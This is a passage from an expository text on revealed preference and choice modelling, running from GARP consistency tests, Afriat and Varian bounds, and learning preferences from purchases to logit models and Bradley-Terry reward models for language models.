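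One remedy is to assume that people's tastes within a group of goods, such as vegetables, don't depend on what else they buy. Choices must then satisfy GARP within each group as well as overall. When Crawford and Tian divided 24 goods into six groups of four, the pass rate for random choices over 10 purchases fell from 99.96% to at most 7%. But a consistent person can now fail the test because the analyst grouped the goods wrongly.

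### Consistency in an experiment and its link to wealth

Experimenters can avoid the problem by using two goods and budgets that cross often. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) did this with 1,182 adults from a representative panel of Dutch households. Each person made 25 choices online, each time dividing points between two accounts at an exchange rate that varied at random. The computer then picked one round at random and paid out one of its two accounts, each with a 50% chance, at €0.25 a point. The two goods were points paid if the first account was chosen and points paid if the second was.

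The efficiency index averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations. A long tail of low scores pulls the average down. *Decisionmaking Quality* (Silverman, 2015) reports a median of 0.930, with a quarter of people at 0.998 or above and a tenth at 0.676 or below. People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones.

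The researchers then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of whoever mainly handled the household's finances. Among 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 18% more wealth at the same income, education, occupation and family structure (p = 0.017). Their main estimates ranged from 15% to 19%. Controlling for income in two earlier years hardly changed the result. When they measured wealth in euros instead of logarithms, which let them include households in debt, the link was less certain (p = 0.054).

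Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions, which shows up in the experiment and also helps people build wealth. The correlations fit that reading, but something the survey didn't measure could affect both consistency and wealth. If the ability is general, people who are consistent in experiments should also be consistent in shops.

### Consistency in supermarkets

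Echenique and colleagues tested GARP on the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern city between 1991 and 1993. They combined purchases into 26 four-week periods and treated each brand as a separate good. They found that 396 households violated GARP, and all but one of those also violated the weak axiom.

Most of the violations were small. A typical household had two contradictory pairs of periods out of a possible 325. The money-pump index averaged about 6% of spending, or $12.80 on a monthly food bill of $213. Errors in the recorded prices might explain violations of that size, because the data contained shelf prices and some shoppers used coupons. When the researchers used the spread of coupon discounts as the size of the error, they found that error could explain every violation. Their test is lenient by design, though, and it assumes that an extra dollar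 was worth the same to a household in every period.

They also ran the random-choice check, replacing each household's purchases with random ones on the same budgets. Only 3 or 4 of the 494 then violated GARP, so real shoppers were far less consistent than random ones. Crawford and Tian's argument suggests this is because violations require concentrated spending. Random shoppers spread their money thinly over dozens of brands, while real households probably buy only a few in any month. A test with almost no power against random choice can therefore still detect many real violations, and its power against random choice may be a poor guide to its power against the mistakes people actually make.

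Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested the same people in both settings. They invited regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China to a 22-choice experiment much like the Dutch one, and 1,055 took part. They also had records of the participants' meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months.

The average efficiency index was almost the same in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But people who scored high in one setting didn't tend to score high in the other. The correlation was close to zero for this index, the money-pump index, the Houtman-Maks index and a fourth measure.

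The similar averages are also misleading, because a score of 0.94 was much harder to get by chance in the experiment than in the supermarket. For each person, the researchers shuffled the shares of spending between rounds while keeping the budgets fixed, and checked whether the real choices scored higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the experiment 77% of people passed this check, but in the supermarket only 23% did.

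This counts against a single general ability, though less heavily than a correlation of zero might suggest, because the supermarket scores were noisy. The same person's scores in different years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19, and a measure that noisy could hardly correlate strongly with anything else. Part of the noise may come from the prices, which the researchers had to construct by averaging over all the kinds of meat or vegetables a person bought in a month. In a second experiment, where 302 people faced three different tasks with clear budgets, scores had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41 between tasks. That suggests some shared skill, at least among similar tasks on a screen. These results don't overturn the Dutch wealth correlation, but they make the explanation for it less secure.

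### What a pass and a failure license

Someone who passes GARP has chosen as if maximizing a stable utility function, though she may not have had one in mind and the function may be a strange one. In the Dutch experiment, a person who put every point into the first account in every round would score a perfect 1. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever the first was more expensive, she could have had more points for the same risk by switching to the second. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and tested all 50 together. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

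A pass also doesn't show that the person spent her money well over time, because GARP takes each budget as given. Suppose someone buys (1,1) at prices (1,1), spending 2, and later buys (2,2) at prices (2,2), spending 8. These choices pass, but buying the larger bundle at the low prices and the smaller one at the high prices would have cost 8 in total instead of 10.

The more purchases a record contains, the more an analyst can infer from a pass about choices outside it. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare ten consistent purchases to passing a ten-question multiple-choice exam, which a student might do by guessing. They prove that if budgets are drawn at random and a person's purchases change only gradually with prices, then with enough purchases the test will detect anyone whose behavior is more than a chosen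 distance from utility maximization, with whatever probability the analyst wants. A pass then means that the person is probably close to maximizing some utility function. But to calculate how many purchases are enough, the analyst must know how sharply purchases can respond to prices, which is hard to find out.

A failure is more definite, but it shows only that no strictly increasing utility function over the listed goods fits the listed prices and purchases. As with the man's contradictory purchases in the first section, the person may have made a mistake, changed her tastes or shopped for someone else. She may also have followed a rule of thumb, or the recorded prices may be wrong. Even someone who maximizes utility perfectly can fail if goods come only in whole units. If she likes two bundles equally and can't use the leftover money, she loses nothing by choosing the more expensive one.

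Splitting the record can help separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues scored each customer's purchases in two seasons separately and then together. If tastes differ between the seasons, combining them should lower the score more than combining random splits of the same purchases. The drop for spring and fall was 0.012, compared with 0.009 for random splits (p = 0.005), and further estimates suggested that people leaned more towards vegetables in spring. The drop for summer and fall was 0.008, compared with 0.007 for random splits, a difference that could easily be chance.

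## Recovering a preference and bounding the next choice

A woman buys bread and milk on two occasions and spends 10 each time. When a loaf costs 1 and a pint costs 2, she buys (6,2), or six loaves and two pints. When the prices swap to (2,1), she buys (2,6). Each bundle would have cost 14 on the other occasion, more than she spent, so she never turned down one for the other, and her choices pass GARP. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function fits them. An analyst can construct one to predict what she'll buy at other prices, but other utility functions will fit her choices too.

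### Building a utility function from two purchases

With a utility u and a value of extra money λ for each purchase, Afriat's inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂.

The 4 is the extra money the other bundle would have cost. Setting both utilities to 10 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities. The first purchase then limits the utility of any other bundle to 10 + (x₁ + 2x₂ − 10), or x₁ + 2x₂, and the second limits it to 2x₁ + x₂. Taking the lower of the two limits gives a utility for every bundle:

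u(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂).

Everything she could afford at prices (1,2) has x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 10, and (6,2) reaches 10. Likewise, (2,6) reaches the maximum of 10 at prices (2,1). But (4,3) and (10,0) also reach 10 on the first budget, so the function doesn't uniquely predict her choice there. If she has 8 to spend at prices (1,1), the function predicts (4,4), with a utility of 12.

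Other solutions to the inequalities give different predictions. With both λs at 1, u₂ can be anything from 4 below u₁ to 4 above it. If u₂ is 3 above u₁, the predicted purchase becomes (2.5, 5.5). In general, if u₂ − u₁ = d, the predicted purchase includes 4 − d/2 loaves, so the prediction can be anything from 2 to 6 loaves.

A smooth function with a different shape, x₁^0.37 + x₂^0.37, fits both purchases almost exactly and also predicts (4,4) at prices (1,1). But with 12 to spend at prices (3,1), it predicts about (1.4, 7.9), while the first function predicts twelve pints and no bread.

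### Varian's bounds

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to forecast purchases without assuming a particular form of utility function. The forecast is the set of bundles that the person could buy next without violating GARP.

At prices (1,1), the woman's two earlier bundles would each cost 8, so whatever she buys with 8 is revealed at least as good as both. Suppose she bought (7,1). That bundle would have cost 9 at prices (1,2), when she spent 10 on (6,2), so she had already revealed a strict preference for (6,2) over (7,1), which contradicts the new choice. The same contradiction arises whenever she buys more than six loaves, and (2,6) rules out fewer than two in the same way. Buying any amount from two to six loaves is consistent with her earlier choices.

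Varian's approach also bounds how she ranks bundles she has never bought. If more is better, she prefers (7,3) to (1,4), because (7,3) has more of both goods than (6,2), which she bought when (1,4) cost only 9. But we can't tell from her purchases whether she prefers (4,100) to (6,2), since she may have almost no use for a seventh pint.

The bounds can also be useless. If she has 16 to spend at prices (1,1), any division of the money is consistent with her earlier choices, because she couldn't have afforded any of these bundles before. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (Blundell, Browning and Crawford, 2008) tightens such bounds by estimating how purchases change with income at fixed prices. Suppose this woman's purchases double when her budget doubles. She would then buy (12,4) with 20 at prices (1,2), and (4,12) with 20 at prices (2,1). Adding these two bundles to the record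 limits her choice at prices (1,1) to between 4 and 12 loaves. The estimates usually come from comparing households with different incomes, so the tighter bounds depend partly on other people's choices.

*Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf, 2026) applies similar bounds to a survey in the southern Appalachians, where acid rain has damaged streams and forests. Residents chose repeatedly from menus of restoration plans. A household's willingness to pay for a plan is the price rise that would exactly cancel its gain from the improvement. If the household would pay $30 but not $100, its willingness to pay lies between those amounts. Combining many such inequalities, Banzhaf put the average household's willingness to pay for one set of improvements between $44 and $210. Inconsistent answers don't explain the width of this range, since 97% of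 the observations fitted without any allowance for error. A mixed logit gave $49, but the precision of that estimate comes largely from the distributions the model assumes for tastes and random errors.

### When more choices settle the preference

Suppose the woman does buy (4,4) at prices (1,1), and next has 20 to spend at prices (2,3). Her first two purchases alone would be consistent with her buying anything from no loaves to almost ten, but after buying (4,4) she must buy at least four to remain consistent. If she bought (1,6), for example, she would be turning down (4,4), which also costs 20. But (1,6) cost only 7 when she spent 8 on (4,4), so she has already revealed the opposite preference.

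In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2017; published in 2021), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert ask when this narrowing continues until only one preference is left. They study choices between pairs of options instead of purchases from budgets. An experimenter, Alice, offers Bob more and more pairs, and after each choice she picks any preference that fits all his choices so far. Under certain conditions, her picks converge to Bob's true preference however she chooses among those that fit.

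One condition for recovering Bob's preference is that Alice's options come arbitrarily close to every possible option and that she eventually offers him every pair of the options she uses. Otherwise, his preferences in the gaps between those options could be anything.

Alice must also exclude preferences with whole regions of indifference. If Bob ranks x at least as high as y, he must strictly prefer some option very close to x to some option very close to y. Without this condition, total indifference would fit any set of choices, as it would in the GARP test, and she could keep concluding that Bob doesn't care about anything.

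The last main condition is that the set of preferences Alice considers is closed, meaning that it includes any preference its members can approach. Suppose the options are amounts from 0 to 1, and Bob always prefers more. Alice never offers him 0, and so far she has offered only amounts of 0.1 and above. His choices fit a preference that ranks 0 equal to 1, puts 0.05 last and rises steadily from there. When Alice offers smaller amounts, she can move the worst point closer to 0 and fit the data again, so she'll never learn that Bob likes 0 least. Chambers and colleagues show more generally that without closedness, preferences that fit all of Bob's choices can get closer and closer to total indifference, whatever he actually prefers.

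For bundles of goods, both restrictions on preferences hold if Alice assumes a weak form of transitivity and that having more of every good is better. In 1978, the economist Andreu Mas-Colell proved a similar convergence result for purchases from budgets, provided purchases don't change too sharply with income.

Convergence can be slow. Chambers and colleagues also let Bob make mistakes, provided he is more likely to pick the option he prefers. Suppose he chooses between lotteries over three prizes, and his chance of choosing correctly stays above some fixed level greater than one half. The number of choices that guarantees an error below η then grows like 1/η¹⁶, so halving the error multiplies the number by 65,536. This is an upper bound, so fewer choices may be enough in practice.

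Recovering the ranking also doesn't guarantee recovering the utility numbers. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, point out that utilities fitted to more and more choices can converge to the wrong function even when the right one is unique in theory. They prove that the numbers converge to the right values in many standard models of choice between uncertain money payments, if people prefer a payment that is higher in every possible outcome. An analyst can then recover, for instance, a person's beliefs about the outcomes and their attitude to risk.

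### How many purchases are enough

Learning theorists study how many purchases an analyst needs to see to predict the next one. Prices and budgets come at random from a fixed distribution that the analyst doesn't know, and the person always buys the best bundle she can afford. The analyst uses the observed purchases to produce a prediction rule. The goal is to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule will be wrong about at most a fraction ε of future purchases.

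Beigman and Vohra, who first posed the problem this way in 2006, showed that no finite number of purchases is enough if the analyst assumes only that utility is increasing and concave. Suppose bread and milk both cost 1, and a shopper has 8.00, 8.01 and 8.02 to spend on three successive days. She could buy only bread, then only milk, then only bread again, and still pass GARP, because each budget set lies inside the next. Even after a thousand purchases like these, the analyst would have no basis for predicting what she'd buy with 8.005.

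Beigman and Vohra measured this freedom by the fat-shattering dimension, which is roughly the largest number of budgets on which a class of functions can produce every combination of clearly high and clearly low purchases. This dimension is infinite for the class of all increasing, concave utility functions.

It becomes finite if purchases can't jump when income changes slightly. In symbols, if x(p, I) is what the person buys at prices p with income I, then for some constant L

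|x(p, I) − x(p, I′)| ≤ L·|I − I′|.

With L = 2, a shopper who buys (4,4) when she has 8.00 to spend can change her bundle by at most 0.02 when she has 8.01. *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2022) states the resulting theorem that, for a known L, the number of purchases needed grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ, whatever the distribution of prices. The average squared distance between the predicted and actual bundles is at most ε.

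The negative result does not rule out convergence. An analyst may eventually learn any particular person's preference, but without a limit on L, no single number of purchases is enough to learn everyone's.

It also explains why fitting past choices doesn't guarantee good predictions. The function min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂) has two pieces because the woman made two purchases. A function built the same way from 1,000 purchases could have 1,000 pieces, and it would fit those purchases as long as they were consistent, even if they had no pattern that continued in later purchases.

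*Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) therefore assumes a much simpler form of utility. In its main case, the buyer chooses among d goods, with one unit of each available. She can buy any fraction of each good, and each has a fixed value per unit. She first buys the good with the highest value per unit of money, then the next highest, until her budget runs out.

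Each purchase then limits the ratios between these values. If tea costs 2, coffee costs 1 and she buys more tea, she values tea at least twice as much as coffee. If she buys more coffee when tea costs 3, she values tea at most three times as much. The analyst now knows which she'll buy first unless the price ratio falls between 2 and 3. Their algorithm keeps such an interval for every pair of goods. With δ as both the error rate and the chance of failure, it needs on the order of

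d² ln(d²/δ) / δ

purchases to make doubtful cases rare enough.

Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to the order of

[d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

Their algorithm looks for values that make each purchased bundle beat the second-best one by as wide a margin as possible. About d of the purchases are enough to determine the rule, so the rest check it. For 10 goods, with ε and δ both at 5% and the unknown constants set to 1, the two formulas give about 15,000 and 660 purchases. Balcan and colleagues also proved that any method needs on the order of [(d − 1) + ln(1/δ)]/ε purchases, which is about 240 here.

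These guarantees depend on the assumed form of the utility function. If a buyer follows a linear utility function only 90% of the time, Balcan and colleagues can still guarantee an error rate of at most 10% plus ε, though this takes more data. The guarantee is of little use if no linear function predicts her choices well.

The results also assume that one utility function produced every purchase. Purchases from different customers, like Ana and Ben in the first section, may not fit any single function. When most customers share the same values, *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference* (Birge, Li and Sun, 2022) suggests choosing the values that fit the most purchases. How well this recovers the common values depends on how much prices vary, since purchases at identical prices all test the same ratio.

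### Choosing the prices

A seller who can set prices learns much faster. If the seller knows that a buyer values tea between two and three times as much as coffee, the seller can price it at 2.5 times as much and see which the buyer takes first. Either choice halves the interval, so ten purchases shrink it by a factor of 1,024. If prices were random, most price ratios would fall outside the interval, and those purchases would add no information.

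Balcan and colleagues compare the two situations for several forms of utility. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and b is the number of binary digits needed to write down each value:

| Form of utility | Random prices, to predict with error ε | Chosen prices and budgets, to learn the function exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d/ε | b·d |
| Value per unit falls in up to k steps | k·d/ε, if the analyst knows where the steps are | b·k·d |
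| Constant elasticity of substitution | d/ε, if the analyst knows the elasticity | a fixed number |
| Goods used in fixed proportions | a fixed number | a fixed number |

The last row is the simplest to explain. Someone who always uses two spoons of sugar per cup of tea reveals that ratio the first time she buys tea and sugar.

The seller in *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* controls prices but not the buyer's budget. The seller starts with every price at its maximum of 1, then lowers the price of one unsold good at a time until the buyer switches to it. If she switches from coffee to tea when tea costs 0.4 and coffee still costs 1, tea is worth 0.4 times as much to her as coffee. She values some goods so highly that she buys them at any price the seller can set. The seller can't learn the exact values of these goods, but doesn't need them to maximize profit.

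The method needs values that come in fixed steps, such as multiples of 0.01, because tiny differences in value can change the whole purchase. Suppose tea is worth 2.00 times as much as coffee to one buyer and 2.01 times as much to another. If tea costs 2.005 times as much as coffee, the first buyer starts with coffee and the second starts with tea.

The buyer also has to choose honestly. If she knows the seller is using her purchases to set future prices, she may turn down tea at 0.4, hoping to get it for 0.3. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman showed that a seller facing such a buyer may learn nothing, unless her utility is a sum of separate utilities for each good.

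## Training a probabilistic choice model

Suppose 100 customers choose between two sandwiches, A and B, when A costs $1 more, and 60 of them take A. Another 100 face the same choice when A costs $3 more, and 40 take it. No single ranking could produce these shares, because customers with the same ranking would all choose the same sandwich at a given price difference. A single ranking also couldn't explain the choices if one customer had made all 200. Indifference would allow a 60–40 split, but nobody who cares about money can be indifferent at both price differences.

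When choices are noisy or come from many people, analysts model the probability of each choice. In a random utility model, each chooser takes the option with the highest utility, and utility varies randomly across people or occasions.

### From Thurstone to McFadden

The idea goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. A judge who compares the same two specimens on different occasions doesn't always give the same answer. Thurstone inferred from this that the excellence a judge perceives in a specimen varies around a most common value, its scale value S, and that the judge picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment.

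In the simplest version of his law, the fluctuations are independent, follow a normal curve and have the same standard deviation for every specimen. If that standard deviation is the unit of measurement, then

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂,

where x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve that has the observed share of judgments for specimen 1 below it. If a judge prefers specimen 1 in 76% of comparisons, x₁₂ is about 0.71, which puts the specimens one unit apart. Thurstone extended the law to groups in which each judge compares each pair once. He thought this safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

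Duncan Luce, another psychologist, started in 1959 from the choice probabilities themselves. His choice axiom covers any option a in a set B that is part of a larger set A:

P(a from A) = P(a from B) × P(something in B, from A).

Suppose 50% of customers at a lunch counter buy soup, 30% buy pie and 20% buy nothing. Since 50% choose either pie or nothing, the axiom requires that 30% = P(pie when soup has sold out) × 50%, so 60% should buy pie when soup has sold out. The odds of pie against nothing are 3 to 2 whether or not soup is available.

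Luce proved that if every option has some chance of being picked, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a number v such that its probability is proportional to e^v. We can find these numbers by taking the log-odds of each option against buying nothing, which gives ln(50/20) = 0.916 for soup, ln(30/20) = 0.405 for pie and 0 for nothing. Since the odds between any two options are the same in every choice set, these three numbers give the probabilities for every set of these options.

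Luce called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) shows that the axiom holds exactly when the options a person picks from each set with a probability above zero satisfy the weak axiom from the first section, and she splits her choices among them in consistent proportions, as in the pie example. In Luce's own formula every probability is above zero, so even an option that is worse in every respect sometimes gets chosen.

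Thurstone and Luce treated the chooser's own behavior as random. The economist Daniel McFadden, whose main paper on the subject appeared in 1974, treated each person's choice as deterministic. The randomness in his approach reflects what the analyst doesn't know, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). EPFL's *Choice theory* lists three sources of this ignorance: unobserved attributes, unobserved differences in taste and measurement errors. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that the costs and other attributes of the options set a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, at which people switch from one option to another. Raising A's extra cost from 1 to 3 moves the tipping point past 20 of every 100 customers, who then switch away from A.

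Each customer may vary in what they choose, or each may have a fixed preference that differs from other customers' preferences. Both explanations fit the sandwich data equally well, so an analyst would need repeated choices by the same people to tell which is right.

### Deriving the logit formula

McFadden wrote the utility of option i as

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ,

where Vᵢ depends on things the analyst has recorded and εᵢ is everything else. The logit model assumes that the ε's are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that ε is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). Its curve is a lopsided bell with a long right tail.

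Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, reduces the problem to a contest between option i and the best of its rivals. The best rival's utility is at most x only if every rival's is, so we multiply their probabilities:

Pr(best rival ≤ x) = exp(−Σ e^(Vⱼ−x)) = exp(−e^(V*−x)), where e^(V*) = Σ e^(Vⱼ) and both sums run over the rivals.

The best rival therefore also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by V*. If εᵢ happens to equal x, option i wins with probability exp(−e^(V*−Vᵢ−x)). We then average this over all values of x, and substituting t = e^(−x) makes the integral easy:

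∫₀^∞ e^(−t) · exp(−t·e^(V*−Vᵢ)) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(V*−Vᵢ)).

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^(Vᵢ), and replacing e^(V*) with the sum it stands for, gives the logit formula:

P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Vⱼ), with the sum now over the whole choice set.

This is Luce's formula, with V in place of v.

When people choose between two options, the Gumbel curve and Thurstone's normal curve give nearly the same predictions. But Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that once people also choose among three options, the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent, identically distributed errors that satisfies Luce's axiom.

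Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a simpler requirement. Someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If we put out ten identical servings of each, her chance of choosing coffee shouldn't change. Only Gumbel errors guarantee this. With Gumbel errors, the utility of the best of ten servings is on average ln 10 higher than that of a single serving and has the same spread, so all three drinks gain equally. With normal errors, the best of ten has a smaller spread than a single serving, so she would choose her favorite more often.

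### Fitting the model to choices

To train the model, the analyst first specifies how V depends on attributes and price, usually as a weighted sum V = β·x, where x lists an option's attributes and β their weights. For the sandwiches,

V_A = α + β·(price of A) and V_B = β·(price of B),

so α is A's advantage when the prices are equal, and β is the effect of one unit of price.

Next comes the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the choices people actually made. Its logarithm is a sum over people:

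L = Σₙ ln Pₙ(the option person n chose).

The denominator of each Pₙ includes only the options in that person's choice set. Someone who had a single option, like the 600 people in the second section who could afford only B, adds ln 1 = 0 to the log-likelihood.

The last step is to find the weights that make L as large as possible. For one person, ln P = V(chosen) − ln Σⱼ e^(Vⱼ). If we differentiate with respect to the weights, the first term gives the attributes of the chosen option and the second gives the average attributes over the choice set, weighted by the model's probabilities. The gradient is therefore

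∂L/∂β = Σₙ [x(chosen) − Σⱼ Pₙ(j)·x(j)].

If people choose cheaper options than the model predicts, the price component of the gradient is negative, and a step along the gradient lowers the price coefficient. At the maximum, the total price of the chosen options equals the total the model predicts, and the same is true of every other attribute in the model.

Suppose we start the sandwich model with both coefficients at zero, so that it predicts 50 buyers of A at each price gap. A's advantage has a gradient of (60 − 50) + (40 − 50) = 0. The price coefficient has a gradient of 1×(60 − 50) + 3×(40 − 50) = −20. With steps of 0.005 times the gradient, the first one changes only the price coefficient:

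| | A's advantage α | Price coefficient β | Predicted buyers of A, gap 1 | Predicted buyers of A, gap 3 | Gradient (α, β) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | (0, −20) | 0.693 |
| After one step | 0 | −0.1 | 47.5 | 42.6 | (9.9, 4.8) | 0.689 |
| At the maximum | 0.811 | −0.405 | 60 | 40 | (0, 0) | 0.673 |

The last column is −L divided by the number of choices. In machine learning, this is called the cross-entropy loss, which programmers use to train classifiers, and the logit formula is called the softmax function. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that any logistic regression on choice data implicitly assumes Luce's rule. The loss can't fall below 0.673 here because customers who faced the same prices chose differently, and the model has only prices to distinguish them.

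McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, notes that the log-likelihood is strictly concave, so it has at most one peak and an algorithm that climbs it can't get stuck on a lower one. This requires V to be a weighted sum and the attributes to vary independently of each other. If A always cost exactly 1 more than B, for example, no amount of data could separate A's advantage from the effect of price. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network lets the model fit more complicated tastes, but the log-likelihood may then have more than one peak.

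When choices are perfectly consistent, β has no finite estimate. If everyone always took the cheaper sandwich, for example, making β more negative would always raise the likelihood. Analysts usually add a penalty for large coefficients in such cases.

### Willingness to pay

With only two price gaps, we can also find the maximum by hand. The log-odds of choosing A equal V_A − V_B, which is α + β·(price gap):

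| A's price minus B's | Chose A | Log-odds of A | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | ln(60/40) = +0.405 | α + β = 0.405 |
| 3 | 40% | ln(40/60) = −0.405 | α + 3β = −0.405 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2β = −0.811, so β = −0.405 and α = 0.811. Willingness to pay for A over B is the price gap that cancels A's advantage, so that the model predicts an even split. It equals α/(−β) = 0.811/0.405 = 2.

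This 2 is the extra amount the median customer would pay for A. If customers have fixed preferences that differ from person to person, 40% would pay more than 3 extra for A, and another 40% would pay less than 1. The model also predicts that 69% would choose A at equal prices and 23% would choose it if it cost 5 more.

Those predictions assume that log-odds fall in a straight line as the price gap grows. Testing this would require data from a third price gap, because two coefficients fit any two shares exactly. The estimate of willingness to pay is also imprecise. With 100 customers at each price gap, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 3. If the shop raised A's price on days when people wanted A more, the price coefficient would be wrong however many customers there were.

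### The level and scale of utility

Choices depend only on differences between utilities, so they can't reveal the level of utility. In Khakieconomics' *A simple model of choice* (2019), a person whose two options have average utilities of 3 and 1 picks the first with probability 0.92. Adding 50 to both utilities leaves that probability unchanged. Analysts usually set the utility of one option, often the outside option, to zero and measure the others relative to it.

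Anything that is the same for all of a person's options also cancels out. A customer's age is the same whichever sandwich she takes, so the model can't estimate the overall effect of age on her utility. But if α is allowed to vary with age, the model can estimate whether older customers lean more towards A.

Choices can't reveal the scale of utility either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the logit formula in a more general form:

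P(i) = e^(σVᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(σVⱼ),

where σ is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the random part of utility. As σ grows, the best option's probability approaches 1, which is the deterministic chooser of the earlier sections. As σ shrinks towards zero, every option becomes equally likely. But σ and V only ever appear multiplied together, so doubling every V and halving σ changes nothing. The usual logit model sets σ to 1, which fixes the standard deviation of the noise at π/√6, or about 1.28. Thurstone set it to 1 instead. In his units, the sandwich data give a price coefficient of −0.358 and an advantage for A of 0.717, and willingness to pay is still 2.

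This makes it unsafe to compare coefficients between groups. Suppose the shop's regulars made the choices above, and tourists have exactly the same tastes but twice as much noise, perhaps because they barely glance at the menu:

| | Regulars | Tourists |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A at a gap of 1 | 60% | 55% |
| Chose A at a gap of 3 | 40% | 45% |
| Estimated price coefficient | −0.405 | −0.203 |
| Estimated advantage of A | 0.811 | 0.405 |
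| Willingness to pay for A over B | 2 | 2 |

An analyst who compares the price coefficients will wrongly conclude that tourists care half as much about money. Comparing willingness to pay avoids this mistake, because dividing one coefficient by another cancels the scale. If the ratios also differed, the groups would differ in taste and not just in noise, but the analyst still couldn't tell whether one group cared more about money or less about the sandwich. These distinctions don't matter for predicting sales, because tourists respond less to price whatever the reason.

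In the first section, utility numbers showed only the order of a person's preferences. Here the gaps between them also carry information, but they measure a preference relative to the noise, not how strongly anyone feels. Offered two identical bowls of soup, one of them 0.01 cheaper, nearly everyone would take the cheaper one. With a price coefficient of −0.405, the model predicts that only 50.1% would, because it gives each bowl an independent ε even though a customer would like the same things about both.

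### Why the odds ignore other options

If we divide one logit probability by another, the denominators cancel:

P(A)/P(B) = e^(V_A) / e^(V_B).

The odds between A and B therefore don't depend on what else is available. Stata's *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* gives the example of commuters who are twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a new bus attracts 25% of them, the model predicts that 50% will drive and 25% will walk, which keeps the odds at 2 to 1. The model requires the bus to attract the same proportion of drivers as of walkers, even if it actually appeals mostly to people without cars.

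The stock-out in the second section breaks this rule. Everyone bought something in the morning, so a model fitted to the morning's choices would predict that all 50 afternoon customers would buy B once A had sold out. Instead, 10 of them left without buying anything. Each of those 10 may have had a stable ranking, with A first, buying nothing second and B last. Pooling them with customers who rank B above buying nothing is enough to break the rule.

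The model also predicts badly when we add near-copies of an option. Suppose someone is equally likely to take coffee, tea or milk. If we add nine more cups of coffee as separate options, the model raises coffee's predicted share from 33% to 83%. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection to Luce's model in 1960, and transport researchers know it as the red-bus problem. Hausman and Wise called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (1978) and proposed a model in which the errors can be correlated. Mixed models, which let tastes vary between people, also avoid the problem.

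When the property holds, the analyst can estimate how people choose between driving and walking from only the people who did one or the other. Hausman and McFadden published a test based on this in 1984. The analyst fits the model once to the full choice sets and once after dropping some of the options, along with the people who chose them. If the property holds, the two sets of coefficients should differ only by chance.

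### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use the two-option case. In the usual procedure, a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a number r, which plays the part of V. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

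P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)])).

This is the logit formula e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) with the top and bottom divided by e^(r₁). The loss for each comparison is −ln P(the response the person picked), the same cross-entropy as before.

Suppose a model assigns rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 to two responses. It predicts that a person will pick the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if she picks the first and 1.17 if she picks the second. Training then raises the reward of the response she picked and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response she didn't pick. That probability is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so a surprising choice changes the model more.

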